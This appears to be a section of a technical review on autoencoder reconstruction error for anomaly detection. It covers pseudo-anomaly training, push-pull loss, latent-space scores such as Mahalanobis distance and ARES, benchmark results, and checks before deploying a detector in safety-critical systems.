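Pseudo-anomalies are nominal inputs altered to look like plausible anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues list two methods that use them, both by Astrid and colleagues: *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies* (2021) and *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024). The second title suggests that an engineer can use the autoencoder's failures to choose the alterations. This approach would be closer to the normalised autoencoder than adding noise is, because it directs training to inputs with low error.

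Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, explains why training on artificial defects can work for defects that were not part of the training. Bauer argues that the network should act as a projection onto the normal images, returning an image unchanged if and only if it is normal. To train it, he takes a normal image x, a picture of some unrelated texture y, and a random mask m with values between 0 and 1, and blends them:

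x̃ = m · y + (1 − m) · x

The network has to return x. The loss averages the squared error separately over the damaged and undamaged areas and gives the two averages equal weight. This teaches the network to repair the damage and leave the rest unchanged.

Bauer proves that the ideal network keeps the undamaged pixels and replaces each damaged pixel with its average value across normal images that have the same undamaged pixels. He says this averaging can blur a repair when several are possible, but he considers the effect small in practice and adds that detection only needs the output to differ from the defect.

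For outliers between clusters, though, the output may still match the input. Suppose half of all bottles have red caps and half have blue ones, and nothing else in the image reveals the colour. If the damage hides the cap completely, squared error favours the average, a purple cap, just as it favours the midpoint when noise is strong. A bottle that really has a purple cap could then get an error close to zero, although no normal bottle looks like that.

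Bauer also argues that training produces a contraction. If M is the set of normal images, this means that for some ρ below 1,

distance from f(x) to M ≤ ρ · (distance from x to M)

The error would then be at least (1 − ρ)² times the squared distance from x to M. For example, with ρ = 0.5, an input at a distance of 3 from every normal image would have an error of at least 2.25, even in the middle of a gap.

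But a continuous network that preserves its normal inputs cannot have this property everywhere if those inputs form two separate clusters. If it did, applying the network repeatedly would bring every input to one cluster or the other. By continuity, if an input ends up at the left cluster, so do all sufficiently close inputs, and the same holds for the right cluster. The input space would therefore split into two open regions with no boundary between them, which is impossible for a connected space such as the space of all possible images. The contraction must fail somewhere between the clusters, whatever the size of the code.

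The method detects defects very well. Bauer trained a separate network for each kind of product or material and obtained an average AUC of 0.999 on MVTec-AD, compared with 0.630 for a standard autoencoder. On VisA, another set of industrial photographs, the averages were 0.985 and 0.549. The networks did not need a bottleneck, but for some VisA products he first had to remove the background, because unannotated clutter there would have counted as defects.

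These results provide little evidence about gaps between clusters, because the training images are damaged by adding foreign textures to part of the image, and the test defects are mostly local too. Bauer acknowledges that the method cannot fully deal with logical anomalies, where every part looks normal and only the arrangement is wrong. An image that combines familiar parts in a new way can be an anomaly of this kind.

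### Push-pull training

Yamaç and colleagues (2026) add an explicit penalty for copying a perturbed input. Let x be nominal and let x̃ = x + v, where v is the perturbation. The push-pull loss is

‖f(x̃) − x‖ + max(0, α‖v‖ − ‖f(x̃) − x̃‖)

The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, as in denoising. The second pushes the output away from the perturbed input until the distance between them is at least α‖v‖, which grows with the size of the perturbation. Training adds this loss to the ordinary reconstruction loss on clean data, sometimes with a further penalty that keeps the codes sparse. Other distance measures can replace the Euclidean one.

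Suppose x = 3, x̃ = 1 and α = 1. A network that copies the perturbed input returns 1, which gives a loss of 2 from the pull and 2 from the push. A network that returns 3 has zero loss. Denoising alone would also favour 3, but with half the penalty for copying. For any α up to 1, the push therefore changes how strongly training discourages copying, but not the ideal output.

If α is larger than 1, the two terms conflict. In the same example with α = 2, every output from 3 to 5 gives the minimum loss of 2, so the network may overshoot the clean input. Yamaç and colleagues justify such values by noting that real nominal data lie near the ideal set of nominal inputs, not exactly on it. In their tests, the benefit levelled off at α = 2 or 3.

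The guarantee follows from the second term. If its value at x̃ is at most ε, then

‖x̃ − f(x̃)‖ ≥ α‖v‖ − ε

This guarantee holds only at the perturbed inputs used in training, as Yamaç and colleagues emphasise. We can extend it to nearby inputs if the network's outputs are never more than K times as far apart as its inputs, because the distance between input and reconstruction can then fall by at most 1 + K for each unit the input moves. With perturbations of length 1, α = 1, ε = 0, K = 3 and a threshold of τ = 0.1, the guarantee extends (1 − √0.1)/4, or about 0.17, beyond the perturbed inputs. If the clusters are at −3 and 3, it then ends about 1.2 from each of them and does not cover inputs between −1.8 and 1.8.

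Yamaç and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST network they had rebuilt, with 4, 5 and 7 as the nominal digits. In some versions, they trained this network with push-pull, froze it, and then trained a second, nested autoencoder on its codes, also with push-pull.

| Network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, code of two numbers | 0.866 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, code of nine numbers | 0.893 |
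| With push-pull | 0.897 |
| With push-pull and a nested autoencoder | 0.909 |
| With push-pull, nesting and sparse codes | 0.928 |
| With push-pull, nesting, sparse codes and masking | 0.929 |

Enlarging the code raised the AUC by 0.027. Adding push-pull to the enlarged network raised it by another 0.004, which might be due to the random seed. The nested autoencoder had a clearer effect, but only when combined with push-pull. When trained on reconstruction alone, it could copy the codes, and it brought no improvement. Denoising, which corresponds to α = 0, gave a marginal gain, and nesting did not add to it.

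The errors for individual digits suggest why the second stage helps. An 8 had a large error in the image but a small one in the latent space, because the first network had already turned it into something like a 5. The second stage mostly turned a 1 into something like a 7, which gave it a large error in the latent space even though its error in the image was small. A detector that uses only one of these errors could miss one of the digits.

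Push-pull made a much larger difference on degraded photographs. Yamaç and colleagues trained networks on sharp images, which they perturbed with blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression. Push-pull raised the AUC from the ordinary autoencoder's 0.568 to 0.889 on blurred photographs, from 0.440 to 0.946 on rainy ones and from 0.295 to 0.967 on underwater ones. The training perturbations did not include rain or underwater scenes, so a network can generalise well beyond the region the guarantee covers.

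The improvement came with lower accuracy on nominal images. The ordinary autoencoder copied its input almost perfectly, with almost the same error on sharp and strongly blurred images. Push-pull increased the squared error on sharp images by a factor of about 90, according to the signal-to-noise ratios that Yamaç and colleagues report. The error on strongly blurred images was then about 20 times that on sharp ones, which made detection possible.

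### Which methods sample the gap

The methods differ most in where their extra training inputs come from.

| Method | Extra training inputs | Do they reach the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised autoencoder, chains started at training points | The model's own samples | Rarely, because short chains stay near the data |
| Normalised autoencoder, chains started on the decoder manifold | The model's own samples | Yes, if the search in the latent space finds the region of low error |
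| Wasserstein normalised autoencoder | The model's own samples | Yes, if the chains reach it |
| Memory-augmented autoencoder | None | No, but the limited choice of codes may still raise the error there |
| Denoising | Nominal inputs with noise | Practically never for images |
| Bauer's projection method | Nominal images with foreign textures | Only by accident |
| Push-pull | Perturbed nominal inputs | Only if the perturbations point towards other clusters |

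The shuffled patches that trained the Lipschitz discriminator have the same limitation as the other altered inputs. An engineer could try to reach the gaps by using weighted averages of two nominal inputs as perturbed inputs. Yamaç and colleagues recommend perturbations that are similar in principle, which leave one group of nominal data but stay within the join, the space that all the groups span together.

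Without labels, the engineer doesn't know whether two inputs belong to different clusters. If they belong to the same cluster, their average may be a normal input, and push-pull would raise its error. The normalised autoencoder has this problem to a lesser degree. Its samples also fall inside the clusters, but the term for the data lowers the error again there, which it doesn't do in empty regions. This is a strong reason to prefer it for gaps, provided that training remains stable.

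The independent evidence for these methods is uneven. The CMS Collaboration reproduced the main benefit of the normalised autoencoder on particle jets, where it detected signals that an ordinary autoencoder missed, but only with a modified loss and a rule for stopping training in time. This result doesn't confirm the method's scores on images. Tong and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues, and Yamaç and colleagues each found that denoising improved on ordinary autoencoders at most modestly.

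Results from several groups support training on artificial defects. Bauer lists AUCs on MVTec-AD of 0.917 for RIAD, 0.952 for CutPaste and 0.980 for DRAEM, three earlier methods of this kind. His own version scored higher, but that score comes from his own experiments, and the scores for the Wasserstein version and push-pull also come from the groups that proposed them. On the standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues also used a validation set that contained anomalies to choose when to stop training, so an engineer without such examples may not reach the same scores.

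## What the error can be trusted for, and how to check a detector

Plain reconstruction error still detects many kinds of anomaly well, without remedies that require retraining, such as the CMS Collaboration's modified loss. Whether the error is good enough for a particular use depends on which anomalies occur there and whether the network reproduces them.

### Why unfamiliar features get high errors

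In *Two-Layer Convolutional Autoencoders Trained on Normal Data Provably Detect Unseen Anomalies*, Chen and Liu (2026) analyse how a two-layer convolutional autoencoder changes during training, and explain how training on normal data alone can produce higher errors on anomalies. The network compares each small patch of an image with its kernels, which are small patterns of weights, and uses kernels again to build the reconstruction.

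Their proof relies on what they call the cone set of the features, where a cone is roughly all the directions within some angle of a given feature. Chen and Liu prove that the kernels move into the cones of the normal features during training and so align better with normal features than with anomalous ones. Since the network reconstructs every input from these kernels, normal inputs get lower errors. Experiments on synthetic data supported the theory, and plots of training on real data showed the same pattern.

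A much simpler network shows why alignment matters. Suppose it has a single kernel w of length 1 and reconstructs a patch p as (w·p)w. If p also has length 1 and makes an angle θ with w, its squared error is sin²θ. A normal feature within 10° of the kernel has an error of at most about 0.03, while an anomalous feature at right angles to the kernel has an error of 1.

The same network reproduces some anomalies well. A blank patch has an error of zero, and a faint anomalous patch of length 0.1 has an error of at most 0.01, even when it is at right angles to the kernel. If the network has two kernels at right angles to each other, one for each of two normal features, it also reproduces any blend of those features exactly.

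The proof explains high errors only on anomalies whose features differ from the normal ones, so it doesn't conflict with the low errors on half-digits, which consist of normal strokes in an abnormal arrangement. A convolutional layer applies the same kernels at every position, so kernels that match normal strokes can also help reproduce those strokes in the wrong place.

### Recent benchmarks

*Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) compared eight standard detectors on two tables of records, using 20 random seeds. The autoencoder had the highest AUC of the eight on both tables. Niimi also tested a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns each record an energy, with lower energies for more typical records. Some of the average AUCs are below.

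| Detector | Bank customers | Network connections |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.685 | 0.984 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.659 | 0.767 |
| Isolation forest | 0.617 | 0.964 |
| Boltzmann machine energy | 0.713 | 0.995 |
| Autoencoder and energy, average rank | 0.745 | 0.995 |

Averaging the ranks from the autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine worked slightly better than either score alone. Adding any of the other seven standard detectors to the autoencoder either failed to help or made detection worse, so a second score isn't useful just because it comes from a different method.

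The comparison favours the autoencoder in two ways. It trained on 90% of the nominal records, whereas the five non-neural detectors trained on a sample of 8,000. Niimi then scored the full dataset, so the autoencoder had already learned to reconstruct most of the nominal records in the test.

The benchmark also leaves out some difficult cases. The bank customers labeled anomalous are the 11.7% who subscribed to a deposit, and the only network attacks are denial-of-service attacks. Niimi sorted every numerical column into about five bins, so an extreme value is encoded the same way as any other value in the top bin. The results therefore don't show whether the autoencoder would reconstruct records far outside the normal range.

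A good AUC is also weak evidence that the network learned much about normal data in training. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, passed records through a layer of untrained random weights and measured the Mahalanobis distance of their features from the mean for normal data. This method's average AUC over 47 tabular datasets was 0.864, the highest among the methods they compared.

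A version for images had an average AUC of 0.904 over the 27 categories of MVTec-AD and VisA, far above the standard autoencoder's averages in Bauer's tests on the same two collections. Yi and colleagues suggest using their score as a baseline to measure what training adds. An engineer has little reason to deploy a trained autoencoder that does no better than this baseline on their own data.

### What high and low errors show

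A high error shows that the network failed to reconstruct the input. The input may be an anomaly, but it may also be a normal input that was rare in training, or one that lies where a continuous network cannot reconstruct all the data, such as the break in Batson and colleagues' circle.

Some nominal inputs are also harder to reconstruct than others. Goodge and colleagues give the example of a factory whose sensors record varied activity on weekdays and none at weekends. Ordinary weekdays can have high errors, while slight activity on a Sunday, which is anomalous, barely changes the error. A single threshold then produces false alarms on weekdays and misses anomalies at weekends.

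They trace this to the assumption that the residuals x − f(x) follow the same Gaussian distribution for every input. Squared error is equivalent to a negative log-likelihood under this assumption. The factory data break it because the residuals vary much more on weekdays.

Even when high errors are informative, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 8 of them. It also flags about 500 nominal inputs, so only 1.6% of the alarms are real. That is still 16 times the 0.1% rate of anomalies among all inputs, so the alarms are a sensible place to start inspecting.

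How much a low error tells us depends on the type of anomaly. By Bayes' rule, a low error multiplies the odds of an anomaly by

P(e(x) < τ | anomaly) / P(e(x) < τ | nominal)

In the example, this factor is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so a low error makes an anomaly much less likely. But for a type of anomaly that the network always reconstructs well, the factor is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so a low error makes that type slightly more likely.

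An engineer can estimate the false-alarm rate from nominal data that the network did not train on. Estimating how often the detector misses a type of anomaly requires examples of that type, or a convincing argument about the reconstruction error they would produce. An engineer therefore can't certify an input as nominal from a low error alone. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) likewise warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

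### A good AUC with an undetected fault

An overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each type of anomaly, weighted by how common each type is in the test set. Suppose an engineer tests a pump monitor on 190 bearing faults and 10 frozen sensors that repeat a reading close to the mean, with a threshold that allows false alarms on 5% of nominal inputs.

| Type of fault | Number in test | AUC | Faults flagged |
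|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing fault | 190 | 0.99 | 180 |
| Frozen sensor | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Both together | 200 | 0.94 | 180 |

The overall AUC is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.94, and the monitor flags 90% of the faults. You can't tell from either number that it misses every frozen sensor. If the two faults are equally common at the factory, the same network has an AUC of about 0.51 there, and the monitor flags only 47% of faults.

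Mittag and colleagues found that detection performance varied widely with the type of anomaly in a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. They tested eight detectors, including an autoencoder, on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of disturbance. Several detectors accurately identified altered observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how the lander responds to actions remained hard to detect.

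An autoencoder that scores one observation at a time can miss delayed observations, because each one was correct a moment earlier and can look normal on its own. Detecting the delay requires an input that includes either the action along with the observation or several successive observations.

The benchmark compares each disturbed flight with normal flights at the same time step. A lander's state changes as it descends, and its anomaly score may change too. If an engineer compared the end of disturbed flights with the beginning of normal ones, a detector could get a high AUC just because its score rises during every flight.

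### Adding a score for the code

An autoencoder also produces a code for each input, which a detector can compare with the codes of nominal data. If the decoder isn't too steep, a low error together with a code close to a nominal one does show that the input is close to nominal data. Let K be the largest factor by which the decoder can increase the distance between two codes. For any training input xᵢ,

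‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ √e(x) + K · ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ + √e(xᵢ)

The three terms are the distances from x to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of xᵢ, and from there to xᵢ. If both errors are 0.01, K is 2 and the codes are 0.1 apart, x is at most 0.4 from xᵢ. If the clusters are centred at −3 and 3, x then can't be in the middle of the gap between them.

The guarantee is weaker when nominal errors are large. In Bouman's network for the digits 4, 5 and 7, even the best-reconstructed training digit had an error of 8.47. Two inputs with errors of that size could be up to 5.8 apart, even if their codes are identical.

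#### Distance from the mean code

Denouden and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, add the distance from the mean code to the reconstruction error. With m and Σ for the mean and covariance of the training codes, the distance for a code z is

M(z) = √((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m))

They divide this distance and the reconstruction error by their standard deviations on held-out nominal data before adding them, so that neither dominates the total. The combined score can catch inputs on the decoder manifold whose codes are far from all the nominal codes.

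They tested it by training on one MNIST digit at a time and treating the other digits as anomalies. The benefit depended on the code size, as the following AUCs show.

| Nominal digit | Code size | Error alone | Error plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.807 | 0.944 |

For the digit 5, the distance made detection worse with a code of two numbers but much better with 32. With the best code size for each, the error alone reaches 0.920 and the combined score reaches 0.944. The combined score also stays high over a wider range of sizes, which helps an engineer who has no anomalies to test the sizes on.

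The distance made detection worse when the code was very large, at 798 numbers. One likely reason is that the covariance matrix was poorly estimated. At this size it has about 319,000 distinct entries, and each network had only about 5,000 training images from which to estimate them.

These tests had only one nominal digit each, so they don't show how the distance behaves between clusters of different digits. A single Gaussian fitted to two equal clusters of codes is densest at their midpoint, so M(z) is smallest there and codes in the middle of the gap look the most nominal. Shen and Yang's correction would also favour the middle. Denouden and colleagues leave nominal data with several classes to future work.

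Using the length of the code as a second score has the same weakness when the clusters lie on either side of the origin. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) describes a detector for images that an attacker has altered to mislead a classifier. The detector combines this length with reconstruction error at several of the classifier's layers. The altered images moved further from the normal data manifold as the alterations grew, so small alterations may be harder to detect from the error.

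A single Gaussian fitted to the features can detect a gap between clusters if the features bend there. Suppose normal inputs lie around −3 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and two fixed units compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). These two features add up to the absolute value of x, which is about 3 for normal inputs. At the midpoint the sum is 0, six standard deviations below its mean for normal inputs. This effect may help Yi and colleagues' method, which uses random features. For tabular data, they subtract the mean over normal inputs from half of the features, then apply a function that bends at zero, so two equal clusters tend to lie on opposite sides of the bends.

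#### Mixtures and local scores

Zong and colleagues' 2018 detector fits a mixture of Gaussians to the code combined with measures of reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes explain that the method assumes anomalies lie where nominal data has low density in the latent space. The fitted density can be low in the gap between clusters if the mixture has at least one Gaussian per cluster, but with only one Gaussian the method has the same weakness as the Mahalanobis distance.

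*Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong et al., 2019) reports that Zong and colleagues' detector performed very well on network connections. The test did not separate anomalies between clusters from other anomalies, so it does not show how well the detector finds the ones between clusters.

Goodge and colleagues instead compare each input with its neighbours in the latent space. Their method, ARES, finds the k training inputs with the nearest codes and calculates

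r(x) = e(x) − median error of those k inputs

An error of 0.1 gives a local score of 0.08 if the neighbours' median error is 0.02, and 0.04 if it is 0.06. This adjustment addresses the factory example because the detector compares a Sunday with other quiet days.

The adjustment cannot detect a point in a gap by itself, because a well-reconstructed point there also has a low r(x). ARES therefore adds a local density score, based on a code's distance from its neighbours relative to the usual spacing in that area. This score can detect points in gaps, but it may also raise false alarms on a rare kind of nominal input with fewer than k training examples, because some of its neighbours are then other kinds of input.

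The linear autoencoder with clusters at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) shows the difference. Its code is the horizontal coordinate, and all three points below have zero error. The mixture column gives the drop in log-density compared with a cluster centre.

| Input | Mahalanobis distance of the code | Mixture of two Gaussians | ARES, local error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centre (3, 0) | 0.99 | 0 | −0.11 |
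| Empty midpoint (0, 0) | 0 | 17.3 | −0.11 |
| Remote point (30, 0) | 9.9 | 1,458 | −0.11 |

Only the mixture gives both anomalies a higher score than the cluster centre. The local density part of ARES should do so too, but the engineer has to store the training codes and search them for every new input. Denouden and colleagues thought a similar nearest-neighbour search needed too much computation for many applications, so they used a single mean and covariance.

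### Checks before deployment

Engineers can check for many of these failures without collecting real anomalies. They can start by scoring the data mean, averages of two nominal inputs from different clusters, and blank images at several brightness levels (or constant readings for sensor data). They can also score nominal inputs scaled to several times their normal range to test for out-of-bounds reconstruction.

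The engineer should compare each test input's error with the errors of nominal inputs held out of training. If only 2% of those inputs have a lower error, the detector treats the test input as more normal than almost all of them. Averages of inputs from the same cluster serve as a control, because averaging alone can lower the error. The engineer also has to check that a midpoint between two clusters is far from all the nominal data, since clusters may overlap.

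These tests cover only the places an engineer thinks to check. To find others, the engineer can start from many random codes, including some far outside the training codes, and adjust each code z to lower the error of its decoded output, e(D(z)). Bouman found such low-error images for MNIST. The engineer then needs to compare the errors with those of decoded nominal codes and inspect the outputs, since some may be valid rare cases. A search that finds no low-error outliers is only weak evidence that none exist.

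Repeating these checks with several random seeds shows how much the results depend on a single training run. In Niimi's bank test, the autoencoder's mean AUC had a standard error of 0.004 over 20 seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.018 between single runs. An AUC difference of 0.01 between two detectors trained once each would therefore mean little. The engineer should compare the errors of individual test inputs across seeds as well as the AUCs.

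Anomalies in the training data require a separate check, since even 1% lowered the AUC in Tong and colleagues' experiments. The engineer can split the training data in half, train a network on each half, and score every record with the network that did not train on it. Records with a high error from that network but a low error from the other are worth inspecting. This won't reveal a type of anomaly that occurs in both halves, so the engineer can also add a few known faults to the training data and measure how much the error on similar faults falls.

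If examples of real faults are available, results for each type of fault are more useful than one overall score. The number of examples also matters, because a detector that misses 10% of some type of fault has about a 4% chance of catching all of 30 independent examples.

### Use in safety-critical systems

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how a detector can contribute to a safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Independent testers then check the model before deployment with inputs that test the limits of its performance. For an autoencoder, blank inputs and cluster midpoints would be natural additions to those tests.

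After deployment, a detector can monitor whether the system is still operating under the conditions its developers assumed. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish inputs outside the operational design domain from inputs inside it that the model has not learned. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the model may not have learned that sign from a few training images.

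An autoencoder could miss the Chinese sign, because the sign may consist of familiar shapes and colours that the network reproduces well. It could flag the rare European sign, which would be a false alarm if the aim is to detect foreign signs but a useful warning if the sign classifier is also unreliable on that sign. A third sign may be common in the training data but still confuse the classifier because of how developers trained the classifier. A separate autoencoder could reconstruct this sign accurately, so a low error would not show whether the classifier recognises it.

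Changes in lighting and sensor faults can be hard to detect for the same reasons as blank and remote inputs. Hodge and colleagues mention a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Night images can be dark and low in contrast, which may lower their reconstruction error just when the vision model becomes less reliable. They also mention software that expects degrees Celsius but receives Fahrenheit. A temperature of 20 °C then arrives as 68, and a network that extrapolates along the temperature direction may reconstruct it well.

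Mittag and colleagues suggest that a learning agent can hand over to a person or switch to a safe controller when a detector raises an alarm. If the detector misses an anomaly, the agent stays in control and its actions affect later observations. For faults that change the agent's actions or their effects, they therefore run the disturbed simulation live instead of editing a recorded flight. They also measure how long each detector takes to respond, because an alarm after the lander has crashed is too late even if it raises the AUC.
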